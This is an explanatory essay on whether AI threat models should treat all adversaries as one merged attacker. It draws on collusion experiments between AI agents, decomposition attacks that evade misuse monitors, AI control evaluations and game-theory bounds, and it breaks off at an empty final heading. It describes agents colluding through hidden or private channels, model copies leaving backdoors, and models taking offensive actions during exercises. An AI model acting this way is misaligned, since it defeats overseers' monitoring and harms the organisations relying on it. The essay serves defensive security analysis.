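# Is It Safe to Treat All Adversaries as One Worst-Case Attacker in AI Threat Modeling?

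## What does it mean to treat all adversaries as one attacker?

A threat model describes the attacks that a defender intends to withstand. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because no system can withstand every attack, and calling a network safe means little without specifying from whom and against what. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) says that a threat model usually covers who might attack and why, what the attackers can do, which guarantees the defender wants and under what circumstances, and how an attack on those guarantees could plausibly go. The paper is about the security problems that arise when AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with some independence, interact with one another.

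As an example, a small company runs three AI agents. A coder writes the company's software, and a reviewer checks it. Both are copies of one supplier's model, meaning running instances that have the same weights (the numbers that training produced) but their own tasks and contexts. A bookkeeper pays invoices and runs on another supplier's model. There is also a hacker outside the company.

The assets are the customer records and the money in the bank. The company cannot vouch for any of the three agents, so it lists them as possible adversaries along with the hacker. Their abilities differ. The coder can change the software, the reviewer can approve a change, the bookkeeper can send money, and the hacker can write emails and probe the website. Their knowledge differs too, since the bookkeeper has seen the account numbers and the coder has not. The hacker wants money, but the company does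 not know whether the agents have any goal beyond their tasks.

The last entry is the loss, the harm that the defender counts, which depends on the defence and on what every adversary does. This entry is easy to leave vague. If the company counts only stolen money, an agent that passes customer records to the wrong employee causes no counted loss. Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky describe the same problem in cryptography in *MPC with Friends and Foes*. Classical definitions of privacy don't limit what honest participants may see, so a leak from one honest participant to another does not count as a violation.

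The company could describe four separate adversaries, but then it would have to guess how they would treat one another. A common shortcut is to imagine one merged attacker who controls all four parties, knows everything that any of them knows, and directs them according to one plan. Cryptographers call this a monolithic or centralised adversary.

### The assumptions inside the merged attacker

The shortcut assumes that all adversaries pool their abilities, pool their knowledge and share a goal. The company could make any one of these assumptions and reject the other two.

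Pooled abilities means that the company expects the parties' separate powers to combine in the most damaging way, even without any agreement among them. Suppose the coder switches off a password check to make a failing test pass, and the reviewer overlooks it. A week later the hacker, who has been trying websites more or less at random, gets in. The three never communicated and all wanted different things, but the loss would not have happened without each of them. A company that worries about this will list all the parties' permissions together and ask what harm they could do in combination.

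Pooled knowledge means that every party knows whatever any one of them learns. Suppose the agents write their notes to a common log and the hacker has stolen a password for it. All four can now know the same things, but they still cannot use one another's permissions, so the hacker can read the account numbers but cannot send a payment. They also still have different goals, since the hacker wants money and the bookkeeper may only be trying to balance the books.

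Parties that share a goal rank the possible outcomes in the same order, but one can still ruin another's plan if they can't communicate. Suppose the coder and the reviewer are copies of the same model, and both aim to keep the company from replacing it. The coder hides a backdoor, a secret way into the system, in an update. The reviewer finds it and doesn't know who put it there or why. It reports the backdoor because the company will keep a reviewer that catches flaws.

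If all three assumptions hold, the coder writes the backdoor, the reviewer knows to approve it, the hacker knows where to find it, and the bookkeeper records the missing money as a routine payment. None of them asks for a bigger share or betrays the others.

Cryptographers already pull some of this apart when they distinguish malicious from semi-honest parties. A malicious party may break the rules of a protocol in any way. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it should not know from the messages it sees. Abraham, in *The power of the adversary*, notes that an adversary who controls only semi-honest parties can still combine everything that all of them have seen. So the knowledge is pooled, while the power to disrupt anything is absent. (Abraham also describes grades in between, such as a party that can stop responding or drop messages but cannot lie.)

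The distinction affects how many corrupt members a system can tolerate. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed in 1988 that a group with private channels between its members can compute any function of their secret inputs with perfect security, as long as fewer than half of the members are semi-honest, or fewer than a third are malicious. A group of nine can therefore tolerate four semi-honest members but only two malicious ones.

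### Where analysts make the move

The single attacker is most explicit in the theory of secure multiparty computation, which studies how several parties can compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the bidders want to learn who won and at what price, and nothing else. In *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* (2001), Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues wrote that researchers usually model adversarial behaviour as "a single algorithmic entity" that can take control of some of the parties.

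The standard test of security then compares the real situation, in which the parties run the protocol, with an ideal one, in which they privately give their inputs to an imaginary trusted party who computes and returns the results. The protocol passes if, for every adversary who attacks it in the real situation, some adversary in the ideal situation could produce essentially the same outcome. Each situation has only one adversary, however many parties it controls.

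In the pooled model described in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction* (Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen, 2009), the adversary gets the entire history of each party it takes over, including data the party was supposed to delete, because the other parties cannot check that it was deleted. In every round, the adversary also reads what the honest parties have sent to the parties it controls before it decides what any of those parties will send. Abraham lists five decisions a modeller must make about an adversary's power, including its computing resources and whether it may pick new victims as it goes, but the list does not include the number of adversaries.

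However, the modeller has to limit which parties the adversary can take over because, as Cramer and colleagues observe, security has no meaningful definition if every participant is corrupt. Likewise, if the company puts the agents, the hacker and its entire staff under one adversary, nobody is left to defend the company.

A similar assumption now appears in work on AI. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that cybersecurity researchers typically assume all compromised machines collude under one very powerful adversary, and that a similar assumption may apply to groups of AI agents. In AI control evaluations, testers check whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get round them, and they commonly let all copies of the untrusted model follow one plan.

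A developer's risk assessment can adopt some of the assumptions behind the merged attacker without adopting all of them. Anthropic focused the sabotage section of its February 2026 Risk Report on "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", the possibility that a model pursues a harmful goal consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. For a model that runs as many copies, this amounts to assuming that the copies share a goal, which does not in itself require them to communicate. Anthropic also considered context-dependent misalignment, where a harmful goal appears only in a narrow set of situations and the model does nothing elsewhere to further or hide it, so one copy might well expose another. Anthropic judged both possibilities unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6, its model at the time, but called its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker.

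A model can also help another model that shares its goal even if the two never run at the same time. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists among its pathways to harm backdoors that a model might leave in code to help future misaligned models.

### Two claims in the word "conservative"

The usual defence of treating all adversaries as one attacker is that doing so is conservative. Cramer and colleagues concede that assuming cheating parties coordinate might seem overly pessimistic. They argue that coordination is the worst case for the honest parties, so "nothing is lost, security-wise", and that the assumption simplifies the definition of security.

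Let L(d, a) be the loss when the defender uses defence d and the untrusted parties' combined actions are a. An estimate E(d) is conservative if it is never too low, meaning that E(d) ≥ L(d, a) for every a that can occur. Whether treating all adversaries as one attacker gives a conservative estimate depends on which losses the defender counts and on what the imagined attacker can do and would want to do.

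The other claim is about the decision. The company wants the number so that it can choose a defence, and that choice is conservative if, when the assumption behind it is wrong, the company is no worse off than it would be with an available alternative.

Some invented figures show how these differ. Suppose the company can afford one of two defences. Isolation cuts every link between the agents. Cross-checking keeps the links so that the agents can inspect one another's work and report what they find.

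| Defence | Loss against the merged attacker | Loss against separate adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Cross-checking | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Against the merged attacker, cross-checking does more harm than good, because the inspectors are part of the attack and the links give them more to exploit. So the company picks isolation. If the adversaries are in fact separate, both estimates were conservative, since isolation costs $400,000 rather than $600,000 and cross-checking would have cost $100,000 rather than $1,000,000. But choosing isolation was not conservative, because it cost the company $300,000 more than cross-checking would have. The estimate for cross-checking was $900,000 too high and the estimate for isolation only $200,000 too high, so the company ranked the defences in the wrong order.

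Isolation can still be a reasonable choice. It limits the company's loss to $600,000, while cross-checking would have limited it to $1,000,000. If the company cares only about the average loss, and these two cases are the only ones, isolation is better once the chance of a united attack passes three in seven, or about 43 percent. A company that a loss of $1,000,000 would bankrupt might reasonably choose isolation even if a united attack were much less likely. The choice depends on probabilities and on what the company can survive, so calling an option "conservative" is not enough to justify it.

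On a plain reading, Cramer and colleagues' remark that nothing is lost is about the estimate. They are defining when a protocol counts as secure, and a protocol that survives coordinated cheating has passed a hard test. Their remark does not cover an engineer's choice between a slow protocol that passes and a fast one that fails.

### Untrusted and hostile

Treating all adversaries as one attacker also means treating every untrusted party as hostile. A party is hostile if it works against the defender, but it is untrusted whenever the defender lacks good enough evidence to rely on it. The hacker is both, while the bookkeeper is untrusted on the day the company installs it but may be harmless.

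A developer can guard against a model without believing it is hostile, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. The company thought it very unlikely that the model had dangerous coherent goals, but still relied on monitoring and security controls to manage the remaining risk. Its list of ways a model could do serious damage includes persistently pursuing a dangerous goal, occasionally pursuing one, and making more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. A model that made only innocent mistakes would therefore belong in the threat model even though it had no hostile goal.

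Some real cases fall in between. Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, and called the actions misaligned. It also found that the models never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they had been given, that in some cases they tried to stop the task, and that each incident involved a single instance that made no attempt to coordinate with other agents. When Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. This is a developer's account of its own models, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the models gave people reason to distrust them without joining any plot against those who ran the exercises.

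The difference between a blunder and an attack may not matter much for estimating harm, because a hostile party could often do on purpose whatever a careless one does by accident, but it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on what they call the source of intent. The damage may look the same whether a human operator ordered it or the agent's training produced it, but the first calls for something like user access controls, and the second for changing the agent's rewards or monitoring its behaviour more closely. Similarly, better training may fix the company's reviewer if it approves bad code out of carelessness, but if it is colluding with the coder, the company needs a reviewer from somewhere else.

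So a defender who treats all adversaries as one attacker needs to answer four questions. Are these parties likely to collude, or is collusion only a convenient assumption? Could the resulting estimate be too low for any kind of loss the defender cares about, including losses that a single well-organised attacker would have no reason to cause? Do copies of one model share knowledge and goals in practice, or just weights? If the parties are divided, or allied only partly and temporarily, how much protection has the defender given up by planning as though they were one?

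## Why do security analysts assume that adversaries collude?

The company with three AI agents could test its defences separately against the coder, the reviewer, the bookkeeper and the hacker, pass all four tests, and still lose its money to two of them acting together. This risk is probably the best reason to assume collusion, and researchers have measured several versions of it. The assumption also saves work, because testing against one combined attacker is easier than testing against every possible alliance. And a defender can rarely check whether two parties are in contact or close every channel between them.

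### Safe one at a time, unsafe together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker with access to two language models, a highly capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that complies but often can't carry them out. The attacker gives the hard but harmless part of a task to the first model and the easy but malicious part to the second.

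In one experiment, the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, succeeded at most about 3 percent of the time, and Claude 3 Opus, the stronger one, never did. Together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. Other pairings gained less. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded 24 percent of the time alone and 50 percent with Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the programming questions and GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between 3 and 43.

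One person combined the abilities of the two models, which did not collude and shared no goal. A developer that tested only its own model would have missed the danger. Jones and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to misuse in this way, because it never has to produce anything malicious.

They also note that if all the available models are copies of one model, the problem is the same as misuse of that one model. An attacker gains from combining models because the models have different strengths. The company's coder and reviewer have the same weights, so they are more dangerous as a pair mainly because their permissions differ.

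Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), looked for similar effects among attacks on machine-learning models. They divide collusion into two types. In train-test collusion, one adversary poisons the training data by adding harmful records, which makes another adversary's attack on the finished model more effective. In test-time collusion, both adversaries attack the finished model, and the first passes what it learned to the second.

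Duddu and colleagues' main example of test-time collusion is a sale. One adversary wants to find an altered input that the model will misclassify. The search takes many queries, and the adversary usually throws away every answer except the successful one. A second adversary, who wants to copy the model by training an imitation on its answers, needs the discarded data. The first can sell it to the second, or they can split the cost of the queries. The two don't need a common goal or much interest in what the other is doing. The paper compares this to cybercrime markets, where one criminal steals data and another buys it to commit identity theft.

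Duddu and colleagues predict which attacks help others by comparing what the first attack changes with what the second depends on. For example, poisoning can make a model memorise unusual records, and memorisation makes it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. Attribute inference reveals a sensitive trait, such as someone's race. Distribution inference reveals the overall make-up of the training data, such as the share of men. Data reconstruction recovers the training records themselves. The table combines the pairings from earlier papers with the ones Duddu and colleagues tested.

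| First attack | What the second adversary gets from it | Attacks that it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A model that memorises more or treats groups more differently | Evasion, all four kinds of privacy attack, discriminatory behaviour |
| Evasion (altered inputs that fool the model) | Useful query data | Model copying, membership inference, distribution inference |
| Model copying | An imitation to practise on | Evasion, membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference |
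| Membership inference | Known training records | Model copying, attribute inference, data reconstruction |
| Distribution inference | The make-up of the training data | Membership inference, attribute inference |
| Data reconstruction | Recovered training records | Model copying, membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference |

They tested five new pairs of attacks, and in four of them the first attack strengthened the second, though the gains varied a lot. In one test on photographs of celebrities, an adversary had to tell whether one sex made up 45 or 55 percent of the training data. The adversary was right 70 percent of the time with practice models trained independently, and at least 98 percent of the time with copies of the target model. But on one set of images, reconstructed records raised the hit rate of membership inference only from 1.5 to 3.5 percent, and it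 fell back to 2.1 percent when the adversary used more of these records.

The fifth pair was poisoning followed by model copying, and the poisoning made the copying less effective. On one image set, the accuracy of the copy fell from 56 to 35 percent, but the accuracy of the original also fell, from 62 to 34 percent, so the copier was working from a badly damaged model. Duddu and colleagues give the share of poisoned data as 0.05 to 0.2 percent in their text but 5 to 20 percent in their table of results. It is hard to tell from these results what subtler poisoning would do. An attacker who controlled both steps and wanted a good copy would leave out the poisoning.

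They add that an adversary with full access to a model's internals doesn't need to buy someone else's copy, so collusion matters less when one party already has what the other could offer. This fits Jones and colleagues' point about copies of one model.

The researchers carried out both attacks themselves, so their results show how much colluding adversaries could gain, not how often real adversaries find each other and make a deal. Duddu and colleagues also describe their prediction method as heuristic because it relies on correlations, without proof of causation.

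### The number of possible alliances

Duddu and colleagues write that foreseeing every case of collusion is "challenging", and their survey illustrates this. It covers six attacks on finished models, which form 30 ordered pairs of different attacks. Earlier papers had studied 12 of these pairs, and Duddu and colleagues tested four more, so the other 14 are still predictions.

Those are only pairs, but the example company's four untrusted parties could form 11 coalitions of two or more. With 20 parties there would be more than a million. A tester would also need several versions of each coalition, because the same members could have different goals and tell each other more or less.

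For larger groups, Duddu and colleagues suggest assessing one pair at a time. This saves a lot of work, but it can miss harms that require three parties. The break-in through the disabled password check, for example, required the coder, the reviewer and the hacker.

The merged attacker avoids the counting problem because nobody has to guess which alliances are likely. The company can give a team of testers all the permissions and knowledge of the four parties and ask for the worst thing they can do. This is a good reason to use a merged attacker in a test, provided that it is at least as dangerous as the alliances it replaces. But it is not evidence that the parties collude, since the number of possible alliances would be the same if they had never had any contact.

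### Why collusion is hard to rule out

A defender could avoid much of this work by establishing that the parties don't cooperate. The research that followed Jones and colleagues' paper suggests this is very difficult, at least for a company that offers a language model to the public.

If an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent requests, a defender's natural response is to look at many requests together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) treats this as something a defender could realistically do. It reports that a monitor that looked for harmful patterns across separate conversations reduced misuse, but that attackers who split up their tasks could still often get past it.

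A year later, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved a limit on what any such monitor can detect. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a harmful task. One person may be behind all three, or three strangers may each need one piece for their own work. If the person who wants the whole task combines the answers outside the service, the requests can be identical in both cases, even in wording, timing and account details. No monitor that sees only the requests can then tell the two cases apart, however sophisticated it is.

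The company can observe its agents more closely than a public service can observe its customers, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. But a reviewer that approves a flawed update may leave the same record whether it was careless or colluding with the coder.

This is a strong argument for taking collusion seriously, but if the service treats the three strangers as one attacker, it refuses people who have done nothing wrong. Sun and colleagues studied this problem with 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces of work. None of the ten monitors they tested could stop the attacks while blocking at most 1 percent of those requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. On types of task new to the monitors, attackers succeeded at least 99 percent of the time after one attempt and every time after two.

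A monitor can do better when legitimate customers keep returning through recognisable accounts and attackers arrive through new ones, because the newness of an account is then a useful warning sign. This advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from each refusal. Sun and colleagues conclude that the service needs something from outside the stream of requests, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

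### What AI agents do with a private channel

The company might instead try to stop its agents from communicating with each other. It would have to close the obvious channels, such as direct messages, and then consider shared logs, file names and code comments. Even that would not be enough in general, because agents can hide messages in the ordinary traffic they need for their work.

AI agents have already used such channels. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of agents coordinating through message boards. The study itself examines what happens when researchers give agents a private channel.

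In these experiments, language-model agents work in teams on a shared job. In one setting the agents divide up software tasks, in another they schedule hospital patients and move supplies, and in a third they arrange meetings. Each agent has some private information, such as its skills or workload, and the team has a joint score to maximise. The agents discuss their plans before acting.

The main experiment has three conditions. In the control condition, all agents talk on one public channel. In the "unprompted" condition, two randomly chosen agents also get a private channel, but their instructions stay the same and contain no hint that they should collude. In the "prompted" condition, the two agents get the private channel and are told to maximise their own combined reward.

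Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion in actions separately from collusion in words. For actions, they use each agent's regret, which is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If the other agents could each have earned 5 more points and the coalition members only 2 more, the advantage is 3.

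A second language model reads the conversations and rates the evidence of collusion in them from 0 to 5. In a check on 36 transcripts, its ratings matched the human consensus about as well as an individual human's did.

They ran this on 19 models and compared each with its own control condition.

| Change from the control condition | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
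|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 models (58%) | 15 of 19 models (79%) |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models (11%) | 15 of 19 models (79%) |

The 58 percent counts any rise above zero, however small, and tossing a coin for each model would produce 11 or more rises about a third of the time. When Nakamura and colleagues tested the averages, they found that the private channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, raising the collusion rating by 0.51 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The average coalition advantage, which measures how much the agents gained at the others' expense, rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real increase.

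Even the change in what the agents wrote is open to interpretation. On one of the three rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and an average rise of half a point is far from evidence of a conspiracy. In one unprompted message, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work, which most managers would welcome. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that the private channel gave the pair more room to communicate, and that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

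One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a measurable gain without any instruction to collude. Its coalition advantage rose by an average of 2.18 over 50 runs, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose it for this longer test because it had scored high in the shorter one, and they present the result as exploratory.

Agents that planned to collude often failed to follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". To check whether the order of play had held back colluders that used the model Kimi K2, they let the colluders choose first. The colluders still gained little, although better choices were available. In other tests, colluders that tried to persuade the rest of the team to make worse choices sometimes competed with each other for the same task, and in the worst case their regret rose to 2.77 times its previous level. Across the 19 models, more collusive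 talk was not associated with a larger coalition advantage.

These agents were far from the merged attacker, which never forgets its plan or competes with itself. The experiment shows that collusion is possible and that many models will attempt it when told to. It is much weaker evidence that they will start on their own, and no evidence that every untrusted party will collude all the time. The tasks were also short, and most teams were copies of one model, so teams of mixed models on long projects might behave differently.

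The damage a coalition did depended heavily on its members. In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent controlling the shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful moves and often struggled. When told to harm the hospitals even if it lowered their own reward, coalitions with the supply agent raised the system's overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, where 0 is the best result, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 when they pursued their own reward. The company should probably worry more about a coalition that includes the bookkeeper, which can send money, than about one that has more members.

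The researchers had another model audit the private channel by reading the messages of agents instructed to collude and reporting any coalition plans on the public channel. Over 40 runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. But the auditor could read those messages only because the researchers had set up the channel themselves. A company can't audit a channel it doesn't know about, which is one more reason to plan for the possibility that its agents have one.

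## When does the merged attacker set a true upper limit on harm?

If the company's agents might have a channel it cannot see, the company would want to know the most harm they could cause by secretly coordinating. The loss against the merged attacker is a true upper limit on that harm if five conditions hold, and the proof is short.

Suppose n untrusted parties take actions a1, ..., an respectively. Each action is a complete plan for what the party would do in every situation it might meet. The company has chosen a defence d, and its loss is L(d, a1, ..., an).

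Now let a merged attacker choose all n actions together. It goes through every possible combination and picks the one that causes the highest loss. Call that loss M(d):

M(d) = the maximum of L(d, b1, ..., bn) over every combination of actions b1, ..., bn

The result is that M(d) ≥ L(d, a1, ..., an), whatever the parties do separately.

The merged attacker chooses the combination of actions with the highest loss. Whatever the parties choose separately is one of those combinations, so it can't cause a higher loss. For example, if the coder and the reviewer have three possible actions each, the merged attacker chooses from nine combinations, which include whatever the two agents do on their own.

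The limit still holds if the parties pick their actions at random, because the expected loss is then an average of the losses from the different combinations, and an average can't exceed the highest value in it. If the defence also involves chance, such as spot checks on random days, L is an expected loss. M(d) then limits the average loss, and the company can still lose more than M(d) on an unlucky day.

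The proof does not depend on the parties' motives. It covers a reviewer that approves a backdoor, whether carelessly or on purpose, as long as approving the backdoor is one of the actions the company considered.

### The five conditions

The proof compares losses under the same defence. In the earlier example, isolation limited the company's loss to $600,000. If the company finds isolation too slow and reconnects the agents, that limit no longer applies, even if the agents never collude. When a defence reacts to events, d must be the whole rule for reacting. For example, if the company changes its passwords whenever it spots an intruder, d is that rule, not just the passwords in use on a particular day.

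L also has to count every harm that matters. If it counts only stolen money, M(d) leaves out lost customer records. Cryptographic definitions that don't cover leaks between honest participants have the same gap.

The merged attacker must also be trying to maximise L. Analysts can easily get this wrong because they like to give an imagined attacker a believable goal. Suppose the company's testers play a thief who wants as much money as possible. The best theft they find costs the company $200,000 and leaves the payment system running because the thief needs it. A clumsy intruder who crashes the payment system might cost the company $500,000. The testers' figure is correct for the thief, but it is too low to serve as an upper limit on the company's loss from any attacker.

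*Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (Zhang, 2025) describes a game that shows how a shared goal can hide an outcome. Two team members face a common opponent, and each can either dare or back down. If both back down, each gets 6. If only one dares, they get 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, both get 0. A single player who controlled both and wanted the highest total would have both back down, for 12. Two separate players wouldn't stay there, since either could get 7 instead of 6 by daring.

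Zhang is right that the prediction of 12 is unstable, but 0 is too low for the team's result. Zhang argues that both players would dare, but if both dare, either would do better by backing down. If a mediator privately recommends a move to each player, the highest average total they can reach without either wanting to deviate is 10.5.

Suppose the two players are intruders, and the company's loss is the total they take. Then 12 overestimates the loss, which is safe. But suppose that when both intruders dare, they wreck the server they are fighting over. The company's worst outcome is then the one in which the intruders get nothing, and an analyst who models a single attacker seeking the highest total will overlook it.

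Some models remove this difficulty by assumption. In *Rational Protocol Design*, Garay, Katz and colleagues describe a game between the designer of a cryptographic protocol and one outside attacker, who can also represent a coalition of cheating participants. The designer's only aim is to minimise the attacker's gain, so the designer's loss equals that gain. Garay and colleagues see some practical justification for this and leave other cases to future work. A company would have to check whether its own losses also equal the attacker's gain.

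The merged attacker must also have every option that the parties have when they act apart. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) ranks three levels of team coordination. A team that can communicate throughout a game can bring about everything that a team with only a shared plan and a shared source of random numbers can. The team with the shared plan can bring about everything that a team with neither can. If an analyst gives the merged attacker a shared plan but no live communication, the result is therefore an upper limit only for parties that really can't talk during the attack.

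Ordinary resources also matter. Suppose a service allows each customer 100 requests a day, and its testers model four customers as one attacker with one account. The four customers can send 400 requests a day between them, but the merged attacker can send only 100, so it is weaker than the parties it replaces.

Any test by human experts has a similar problem. M(d) is the worst of all possible combinations, and a team that plays the merged attacker for a week will try only some of them. The worst attack the team finds shows only that M(d) is at least that high, so a company that treats that result as an upper limit in its plans has made a mistake, even if it has met every other condition.

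Finally, the company must not leave out any party whose behaviour could increase its loss. When it writes L as a function of four untrusted parties, it assumes that everyone else, including the office manager, will behave as expected. If the office manager gives a relative the password to the accounts, the loss can exceed M(d). The merged attacker can't include everyone, so the limit always depends on which people and machines the company has decided to trust.

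### How far the limit can be from the actual loss

A limit can be true and still be much too high. For example, suppose a building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door at a time. Two attackers get in if they both choose the unwatched door. They fail if they choose different doors or both choose the watched one.

Suppose the attackers can share a coin toss, and both go to the door it indicates. Whichever door the guard watches, they go to the other one half the time. They can't improve on this against a guard who also tosses a coin, because that guard stops any attempt at least half the time. So a merged attacker succeeds with probability 1/2.

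Now suppose the attackers can agree on a strategy beforehand but have to toss separate coins. The first goes to door 1 with probability p, and the second with probability q. The guard knows p and q, perhaps from long experience with them, but not how the coins will land.

- If the guard watches door 2, the attackers succeed when both go to door 1, which has probability pq.
- If the guard watches door 1, they succeed when both go to door 2, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

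The guard picks whichever door gives the attackers the smaller chance of success. The product of the attackers' chances under the guard's two choices is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can be more than 1/4, so the product can't be more than 1/16. The two chances therefore can't both be greater than 1/4, so the guard can always hold the attackers to 1/4 or less. The attackers reach exactly 1/4 when both use fair coins.

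*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the general idea behind this second case. In it, a team faces a single opponent, and the team members all want the same thing but can't coordinate their random choices. (In this literature the opponent is usually called "the adversary", even when the team members are the attackers.) According to *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024), the members can talk before the game but not during it. They choose the strategies that make their worst possible result as good as it can be.

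Von Stengel and Koller proved that such strategies exist in every finite game and always form part of an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. They also proved that no other equilibrium is better for the team. Iimura extended the result to some games with infinitely many actions. In the two-door game, everyone tosses a fair coin in this equilibrium, and the attackers get in a quarter of the time.

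The other equilibria can be much worse for the attackers. Suppose both always go to door 1 and the guard always watches door 1. Neither attacker gains by switching doors alone, because the attack fails when they are at different doors. They get zero, although they could have had 1/4 by planning together. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses a game of this form to show that a group with a common goal can do arbitrarily worse, as a ratio, if it never forms a team.

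At the other extreme, if one attacker can see which door the guard is watching and can phone the other, they succeed every time. Without the phone, seeing the guard doesn't raise their chance of success above 1/2, because the attacker who can't see still has to guess.

| What the two attackers can do | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| See the guard and tell each other during the attack | 1 |
| Share a coin | 1/2 |
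| Agree on their odds beforehand, then toss separate coins | 1/4 |
| Settle into habits without any agreement | As low as 0 |

All four rows have the same two attackers with the same goal. An analyst who says only that the attackers "collude" could mean any of the first three.

### Who has to commit first

The 1/4 depends on a guard who can respond to the attackers' habits. Suppose instead that the guard decides by flipping a fair coin each night and can't change this rule. The two attackers then don't need a coin. They can agree once to use door 1 every night, and they will get in half the time, which equals M(d) for this fixed defence.

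More generally, against a fixed defence, at least one specific combination of actions always causes the highest loss, so attackers who know the defence and can agree on that combination gain nothing extra from shared randomness. They need randomness only when the defender can learn their habits and adjust. If a company's security rules stay the same for months, the merged attacker's figure should therefore be closer to what a loosely organised group could achieve, provided the group can learn the rules.

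Iimura gives the general inequality behind this. A team that commits first can never guarantee itself more than its opponent could hold it to by committing first. In the two-door game with separate coins, these values are 1/4 and 1/2. By the minimax theorem, the two values are equal in any finite game where each side is a single player who can randomise.

Schulman and Vazirani (2017) measured this difference, which they call a duality gap, for games between two teams of equal size. The gap can appear when each team has at least two members. If each player has two actions, the largest possible gap approaches twice that of two-member teams as the teams grow. A defender's ability to wait and respond may therefore matter as much as the attackers' ability to coordinate their random choices.

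### The price of lacking a shared coin

Basilico and colleagues call the attackers' handicap the price of uncorrelation. It is the team's payoff with coordinated random choices divided by its payoff without them. In the two-door game it is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2.

A merged attacker can be far more likely to succeed than separate attackers. Suppose a building has m doors, all but one of them guarded, and k attackers succeed only if they all choose the unguarded door. They succeed with probability 1/m if they share one random choice and 1/m^k if each chooses independently, a ratio of m^(k−1). With four attackers and five doors, the probabilities are 1/5 and 1/625, so the merged attacker is 125 times as likely to succeed.

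Basilico and colleagues proved that no game with this many team members and actions has a higher ratio. Their proof turns any coordinated plan into an uncoordinated one. One member plays each action with the same probability as in the plan, and each of the others chooses evenly among the actions the plan sometimes required of it. The team then gets at least 1/m^(k−1) of the original payoff.

These are worst cases, and the average is much milder. When Basilico and colleagues generated random games with two to four team members, the ratio stayed close to 1. For two-member teams, it settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. If attackers were playing games like these, the merged attacker's figure would be about 15 percent higher than the figure for a team that had planned well but lacked a shared coin. They also tried other kinds of game. A model of firms competing on price was an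 exception, because coordination seemed to become more important as the number of actions increased.

It is risky to assume that a real security system resembles a random game. In a random game there are probably many fairly good combinations, so an attacker who misses the best one loses little. Engineers often build systems so that nearly every combination fails, for example by requiring two approvals for a payment. Such systems are more like the building with guards on all the doors but one, so the merged attacker's figure could be far above what uncoordinated attackers would achieve.

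In *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, Orzech and Rinard (2023) found a smaller penalty for failing to coordinate in a more specific setting. A team of travellers crosses a network and tries to avoid interceptors, who add to the cost of certain roads. If there are n travellers and m separate routes of equal length, and each road's cost is counted once however many travellers use it, the team's cost is m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n) times as high when its members can't coordinate. With three travellers and ten routes, the ratio is 2.71, compared with 100 in the general worst case for the same numbers.

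Orzech and Rinard say this is because their interceptors can slow a traveller down but can't close a road. A failure to coordinate makes the attempt less successful without ruining it. So one way to judge how loose the merged attacker's limit is would be to ask what happens when the attackers make a small coordination mistake. The limit is probably fairly close if they still get most of what they wanted, but it could be too high by a large factor if they get nothing.

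Analysts may prefer the merged attacker even when it sets a loose limit on harm, because its best plan is easier to compute. Basilico and colleagues note that standard linear programming finds the best coordinated plan, although the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of members. The best uncoordinated plan is harder to find, and no fast algorithm for it is known.

### When the limit is exact

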